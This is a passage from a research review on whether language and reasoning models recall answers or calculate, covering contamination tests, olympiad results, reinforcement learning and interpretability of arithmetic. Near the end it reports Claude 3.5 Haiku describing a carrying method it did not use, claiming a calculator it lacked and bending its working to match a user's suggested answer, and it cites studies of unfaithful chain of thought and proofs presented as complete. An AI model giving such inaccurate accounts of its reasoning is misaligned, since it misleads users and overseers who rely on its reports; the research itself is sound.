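Most of these tests measure how often a model goes wrong after a problem is changed. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific sign of memory by checking whether a model gave the original problem's answer to the altered one. They tested three open reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on school problems in 11 languages. They selected the problems that a model could already solve when kept from writing out its working, since those answers could come from either memory or calculation inside the network.

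They then changed one number in each problem and gave the model ten tries, still without letting it write out its working. In roughly 30% of cases, at least one of the ten answers was the answer to the original problem. For the largest model in English, the share was 32%, falling to 20% when the model could write out its working. In Japanese, the shares were 47% and 26%.

These figures overstate the role of memory. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so even a model that calculated perfectly would match the old answer in those cases. With ten tries, a model could also hit the old number by guessing. But the remaining cases are not all evidence of calculation, though Liu and colleagues suggest that most are. They recorded whether the old answer appeared, and a model that avoided it may have given another wrong answer.

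They also reworded the problems without changing the numbers. The largest model solved 81% of the reworded English problems without written working and 99% with it. A model that depended on exact wording should have done much worse. Some of the 19% of failures without working may be due to chance. A problem that the model solves on one try in ten has only a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being solved at least once in ten new tries, even with the same wording.

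This test gives the most direct evidence of any altered-problem test that models use both recall and calculation. They rely more on calculation when they write out the steps. The models tested are far smaller than the leading ones, so the same proportions cannot be assumed to hold for those.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which uses puzzles that can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

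The standard solution moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Seven disks need 127 moves, and ten need 1,023.

Apple's researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, alongside versions without the extra reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely beyond some level of difficulty. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, hardly helped.

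Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude. He argued that the models had to list every move and ran into limits on output length, and that some had written that they were stopping for this reason. With 15 disks, the list has 32,767 moves. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

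The output limit explains only part of the result. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed and a 13-disk solution does not, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at around 8 to 10 disks. Small errors explain this better. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would complete the puzzle 68% of the time with seven disks (0.997¹²⁷) and 5% of the time with ten (0.997¹⁰²³). Accuracy can therefore collapse without any change in how the model works. Small errors do not explain why the models wrote less working, but perhaps they had learned not to produce very long lists.

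Lawsen's test with programs does not settle whether the models retrieved the method either. The Tower of Hanoi is a stock example in programming textbooks, so a model can write the program from memory. His result shows that the models had the method, and Apple's shows that they could not carry it out step by step for a thousand moves, but neither result shows where the method came from.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's partner unless their own partner is present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but Apple counted the models' failures on such cases as errors. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. These cases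 need a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple, repeating pattern of crossings. But they still saw failures on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they let models solve it in stages.

One of Apple's findings holds despite both replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Apple's researchers suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the river crossing with more than two pairs. That would be consistent with the model recalling a method. But the river crossing also has no rule as simple as the one for the disks. A solver has to search for each move, so the number of moves is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

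### What a new contest problem rules out

A model cannot recall the answer to a problem that did not exist when its training ended. Mathematical olympiads supply such problems every year, and because they require proofs, guessing the final answer earns little credit. New problems can still involve familiar methods, as the first problem of the 2025 US olympiad (USAMO) shows. Given positive integers k and d, the task is to prove that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d.

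Counting from position 0 at the right, the base-2n digit of nᵏ in position i is the whole part of r/(2n)ⁱ, where r is the remainder when nᵏ is divided by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹. Both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so r is nⁱ⁺¹ times s, where s is the remainder when nᵏ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ is divided by 2ⁱ⁺¹. Since n is odd, s cannot be zero, so the digit is at least the whole part of n/2ⁱ. There are at most k digits, because nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ. So i is at most k − 1, and every digit exceeds d once n is at least 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).

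The statement was new in March 2025, but taking remainders and removing a common factor are routine in number theory. A solver who has practised on similar problems mainly has to see that these techniques apply. Solving the problem therefore rules out recall of the answer but not of the method.

For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested reasoning models on that olympiad's six problems within days of the contest. Experienced judges marked the proofs as they would a contestant's. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model less than 5%. Models skipped essential steps as trivial, or checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern continued, yet they routinely presented their proofs as complete. Many of the same models did well in contests with numerical answers. A likely reason is that training which rewards only the final answer does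 not penalize a guess that happens to be right.

This changed within four months. At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the best of the publicly available models that the same group tested, but it earned only 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. OpenAI's experimental model, however, reached gold-medal level with 35 points. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a Google DeepMind system earned the same score. IMO markers graded Google's solutions, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

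Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, in which a familiar pattern is misleading. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal bare and needs 4,048 tiles, but the best one uses the fact that 2,025 is 45² and needs only 2,112. A solver has to find the better arrangement and prove that no other uses fewer tiles.

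In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), scored 100% on that year's IMO problems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), states that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help during the test and that the organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

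Other companies' systems also got perfect scores. Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and InternetUA reports that all four scored 42 out of 42.

In sixteen months, the best result on new olympiad proofs rose from a quarter of the points to all of them. Stored answers cannot explain that improvement. A large store of methods might explain a good part of it, because olympiad problems draw on techniques that contestants study for years, and the marks don't measure how closely a proof resembles an earlier one.

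## Tracing answers to the training data

Researchers can sometimes use a model's training text to judge how much a proof draws on earlier ones, which Olympiad marks cannot show. They can count how often the numbers or facts in a question occur in that text, test whether it contained the question itself, or estimate which documents made the answer more likely. Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers mostly study small open models or infer what a model was trained on from how it behaves.

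### Common numbers and familiar names

In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that language models were better at arithmetic with numbers that occurred often in their training text. A year later, McCoy and colleagues found that models favoured answers that were more probable as text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites both among the evidence that a model's reasoning depends on how often similar problems appeared in its training data. This would be true of a model that stored answers, but also of one that learned a general method and learned it better where it had more examples.

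Those results predate reasoning models. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, but they compared famous facts with invented ones and did not count frequencies. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten invented versions of every text by replacing its names, dates and numbers. The new numbers stayed near the old ones and had to obey the same relations, so if 9 injured and 5 dead made 14 casualties in the original, the replacements had to add up too.

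On arithmetic questions whose answers changed with the numbers, all nine models did worse on the invented texts. The loss was statistically significant for six of them, ranging from 4.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model overall, had the largest loss. Longer reasoning did not help OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 3.1 points over all questions at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 4.4 at its highest.

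However, the models seldom repeated remembered answers. When they got a reasoning question about an invented text wrong, they gave the answer from the real article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Familiarity must help less directly. Perhaps a model that has learned the true figure can detect errors in its calculation, but Tighidet and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Invented names may also be harder to keep track of.

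### Finishing half a question

Contamination is easiest to demonstrate when a model can supply the missing end of a test question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of questions from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word. The models included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size.

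| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but only 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench questions, which were too new to be in its training data.

One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, the related model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question by asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, worked through it and answered 7. This is correct because 2²⁴ is an nth power exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. But the opening words don't suggest 2²⁴, so the question was almost certainly in the model's training data. Llama completed the same words with a different question about divisors.

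Some endings are easy to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, and Llama completed 3. But guessing cannot explain how Qwen completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions with 40% of the text missing. The test shows that a correct answer to one of these MATH-500 questions is poor evidence of anything other than memory. It does not establish that the model relies on memory when it sees a whole question.

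### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on the same benchmark, MATH-500, even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random, each with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a common wrong one raised it by 24.1.

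Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics. They did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were too new for the Qwen model to have seen. The other kinds of reward changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Noise can favour some answers over others because the training algorithm discourages updates that move a token's probability outside a band, for example 80% to 120% of its old value. Shao and colleagues identified this cause in a revised version of their paper. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and random updates can cross either edge. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper edge is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower edge has an effect,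 and it pushes the probability back up. Over many updates, the model therefore becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

Researchers disagree about what this brought out in the Qwen model. Shao and colleagues noticed that it often wrote Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% before training to more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. But writing code more often explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards. If both success rates stayed the same and every answer contained code, the score would rise by 11.5 points to 60.9%, whereas the actual gain was 21.4 points.

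Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to memorised answers. They trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, long expressions with 5 or 10 operations. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random ones gave no reliable improvement. The comparison with competition problems is imperfect because calculating a long expression is a different task, and the correct rewards in the arithmetic test included partial credit for nearly correct answers.

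A simpler objection, from Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, is that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, underestimated what their models could do before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the dispute, gives a corrected starting score of 64.3%. Measured from there, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Wu and colleagues also found that the model did much better before training without the standard chat format, so some of the apparent gain came from getting used to that format.

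Contamination cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on newly generated school problems. In one experiment they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. After further training on these prompts with random rewards, the score of a late version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random tokens contained no problem to solve or remember, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had.

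The 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and typical gains are much smaller. In another of their experiments, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, treats the cause as an open question. A higher score on MATH-500 can come from remembered answers, a useful habit or familiarity with a format rather than better reasoning. A method tested only on Qwen models and old benchmarks may have added no mathematical ability.

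### Which documents an answer depends on

Searching for copies of a question cannot reveal where a model learned a method. For that, Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual documents had contributed to an answer. The exact way to find out would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changed. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

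influence = ∇log p(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(document).

Here ∇log p(document) is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the document more probable, and ∇log p(answer) is the corresponding direction for the answer. If the two directions agree, learning from the document also made the answer more likely. The matrix H corrects for the rest of the training data, which constrain some parameters more than others. It is far too large to compute exactly, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. As a check, they removed the highest-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

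The researchers applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

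For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. Ruis and colleagues found it among the top 500 for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model, in pieces spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample does not explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found steps of the solution in less influential documents.

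The documents that most influenced answers to mathematical questions tended to show how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, many contained the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) or a program that applied it, including a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, even though the numbers differed. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

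Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval, which is right if retrieval means looking up a finished answer. But taking the slope formula from a textbook page and putting in new numbers is still recalling a method rather than coming up with a new idea.

Ruis and colleagues examined documents totalling about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the text that large models learn from. The models might depend on rare documents outside the sample that contain the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and influenced similar questions in similar ways. Their calculation also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. They chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the findings may not extend to hard problems or to much larger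 reasoning models.

### New ability or better odds

Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after this first stage, and researchers disagree about whether that adds any ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this question using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

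Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes a model's chances as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt. But with 100 attempts, the original model almost always solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), while the trained model never solves B.

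Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the models did better when given one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily. The trained models also wrote the kind of solutions that the original models were already likely to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

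With so many attempts, a model can hit the right number by luck. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the original model had solved. AIME 2024 had seven of these. One was too unclear to judge, and for five of the other six, at least one of the model's solutions was valid. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

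More recent results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of the newer Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two combinatorial problems, one of which was finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Scores improved, but often because the models had learned superficial shortcuts.

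In contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished models and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes hard problems that a model could practically never solve, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such findings. In its experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if the first stage of training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics tests don't meet the first condition because the web is full of similar problems, and practice problems that the model never solves don't meet the second.

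*Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise argues that the effect depends on what the model can do beforehand. It cites a 2025 experiment in which models had learned skills separately but had never seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine these skills, and this ability carried over to new combinations. This counts as recombination on the four-level scale, and the evidence is stronger than most because the researchers controlled what the models had seen.

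Whether training gives a model a new ability or only better odds depends partly on the length of the solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete it 36% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution. A finding that the original model "could already" solve a problem therefore means much less for long proofs than for short exercises.

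Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Beyond Compression* with 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME. They gave each model 224 attempts per problem, spread over the original wording, paraphrases, translations and versions with new numbers. The original Qwen3-8B solved 55% of the problems at least once, a version they trained on another model's solutions solved 83%, and Alibaba's own distilled version solved 90%. To reach 90%, Alibaba's version must have solved at least 24 of the 30 problems from 2026, which appeared after the model's release. On easier problems all three solved close to 100%, so training could only reduce the number of attempts needed.

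The only model in that study trained with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, did no better with many attempts than a distilled model of the same family. Li and colleagues caution that the two had different training histories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The ability gained through distillation clearly came from the stronger model's written solutions, which were used as training data.

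All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result. The experiments do not establish how the systems that earned full marks at the 2026 olympiad acquired their skill.

### Theorems in place of worked problems

If models learn methods from their training text, a text that states the methods clearly should teach them better. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*. They had noticed that models applied theorems in response to a keyword, without checking the conditions. For example, models asked whether the Pythagorean theorem held for a triangle leaned towards yes when the question contained "right angle", even if the angle given was not 90 degrees.

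They turned the solved problems in a training set into about 6,400 descriptions of theorems and rules. Each description gave the conditions under which the rule applies, counterexamples, and the role of each object. Further examples showed how to chain several theorems. They trained three small models on this material and, for comparison, on the original solved problems. The table gives the scores on MATH-500.

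| Model | Before | Trained on solved problems | Trained on theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

Both kinds of training material came from the same problems, so the theorem-trained models had no extra mathematics to draw on. The result complements that of Ruis and colleagues, who could only observe which documents mattered, because Peng and colleagues changed the documents and measured the effect. Training on theorems added only 1 or 2 points on GSM1k, the set of newly written school problems, as expected when the difficulty is doing careful arithmetic rather than choosing a theorem.

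The advantage was not universal. On LiveBench, another mathematics test, Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.4% after training on solved problems and 42.4% after training on theorems, and both kinds of training made Mistral 7B worse. The two sets of material differ in style and layout as well as content. Training on solved problems lowered both Llama models' scores on MATH-500, so part of the gap between the methods may come from something harmful in how those solutions were written.

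## What happens inside the model during a calculation

Training data can show where a model might have learned to add, but not how it adds. To find out how, researchers record the numbers inside the network while it answers and look for a pattern in them. They then change some of those numbers and check whether the answer changes as they would expect from the pattern.

### Reading a network and interfering with it

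A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a stack of layers. In each layer, a process called attention copies information from one token's list to another's. Neurons then process each list separately. A neuron becomes active when the list contains a certain pattern, and it then changes the numbers in the list. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines the probability of every possible next token.

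Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these lists. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used probes on Meta's Llama 3 8B in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The probes could reliably predict the answer to a sum only at the final token, and only from about halfway through the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

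Activation patching is a stronger test. Nikankin and colleagues gave the model "21 + 17 =" and saved the output of one component, such as a block of neurons. They then gave it "226 − 68 =" and replaced that component's output with the saved one. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the answer depends on the component. Another test, ablation, sets a component's activity to zero or to its average and measures how much worse the model performs.

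### A network that learned trigonometry

The best-understood example of a learned algorithm comes from a tiny network trained only to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves 17. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

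The network learned to treat each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, then combines two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 only when c is correct.

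With k = 14, the number 50 corresponds to 700/113 turns, or six full turns and 22/113, and 80 corresponds to nine full turns and 103/113. Their sum is 12/113 of a turn after dropping full turns, which is the same angle as for 17 (14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12).

A single value of k separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct 17. The network therefore used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

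Nanda and colleagues found these formulas in the network's activity. For k = 14, one combination of neurons closely followed 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which is nearly a multiple of the expression in the first identity. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it, whereas a network that worked in some other way should have failed.

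In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training sums and failed on others. Over the next 8,000 passes, the trigonometric mechanism developed, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than a store of several thousand answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

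The network's accuracy on the training sums was close to 100% both before and after it changed its method, so testing it on those sums would not have revealed the change. The two methods also overlapped for thousands of passes, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes such a network as containing two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises.

The training data contained sums but no trigonometry, so the network could not have copied the method from it. In that respect, the network went beyond recall. But it learned the method over thousands of training passes, not while answering a question, and then applied the same routine to every sum.

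The method is common but not universal. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image-generating network that added numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task.

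### Rules of thumb in full language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues examined four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and found that they calculate with what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the network were enough to produce most of its correct answers. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and so contributed to the answer 158 for 226 − 68. Others responded to properties of a single number, such as whether it was even. Each rule raised the score of the right answer only slightly, but together they usually gave it the highest score.

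To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implemented a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and it fell less on other sums. The model also made mistakes that a general algorithm would not. Plenty of rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but they supported the correct answer slightly less than on the sums it got right.

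Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use stored rules that each cover many cases, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. A rule for results between 150 and 180, for example, covers about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000. However, the researchers chose the categories of rules themselves. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that processes numbers digit by digit may add differently.

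In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more orderly account of three similar models, including two of the same ones. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and the others place it on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the position depends only on the last digit.

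Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, moving 6 steps and then 9 around the circle with period 10 makes one full turn and 5 more steps, so the sum ends in 5. Moving 36 steps and then 59 around the circle with period 100 ends at 95. That circle alone could give the answer, but each step on it is only 3.6 degrees, so a small error could change the result to 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 helps to rule these out because each of its steps is 36 degrees.

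Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. The open model GPT-J represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and they replaced these with a version built from only nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle. On a measure of how far a patch restores the correct sum, the full activity scored 8.34, the helix 7.21 and a polynomial with nine terms 3.09. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix scored only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full activity, so the models must use something more for that task.

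The middle layers take in angles for a and b and produce an angle for a + b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines them. They suspect that the models use the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that follows the circle with period 10 responds to sums with a particular last digit, as a rule about last digits would, and one that follows the line or the largest circle resembles a rule about ranges. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic patterns but consider them only part of the mechanism. In both accounts, the models do more than look up finished sums, though GPT-J still got about a fifth of the two-digit additions wrong and Llama 3.1 8B got 2% wrong.

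### How Claude added 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of its small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. It had 30 million "features", units that more often correspond to one recognisable idea, such as "a number ending in 9". They then traced which features activated which others, and tested the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

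For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- **Size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the model answers 95.

Some of this is retrieval. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as most people have, and the rough estimate also uses stored associations. But to add 36 and 59, it selects the relevant entries, runs the two paths and combines their results, rather than simply recalling a stored answer. A table of last digits has only 100 entries, but it helps with all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

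The entry for 6 and 9 is also used outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. The model could have remembered this citation, but its prediction changed to 1998 when the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, which shows that the prediction depended on the addition.

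The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. When it completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but they also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which detected the type of expression, pushed it towards multiplying.

### Explanations and written working

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers found the same parallel paths as before and no sign of carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing it internally.

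The explanation could not have helped to produce the answer, because it came afterwards. Working written before the answer can help, but does not always. Lindsey and colleagues compared two problems whose first steps were to find √0.64 and cos(23423). For the square root, the model wrote correct working, and its features showed that it computed √64 = 8. For the cosine, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation, though their method could have missed one.

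When a user suggested that the final answer to the cosine problem was 4, the model worked backwards from that answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8, although the true value is about 0.755. When the suggested answer was different, the model's working changed to match it. In the square-root problem, however, the model still computed 8 and reached the correct answer.

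*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models rationalise their answers on ordinary prompts as well as artificial ones, and that some altered facts between two versions of a question to support a biased answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines the internal activity behind answers that a model settles on before it writes any working. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written working is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reached its answer.

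Some written working may be better evidence than others. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test of whether an answer depends on the working. The test cuts the working short after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, for example, the working might stop after 44 + 58 = 102, before it adds Sunday's 88. If the model still answers 190, it did not need the remaining steps.

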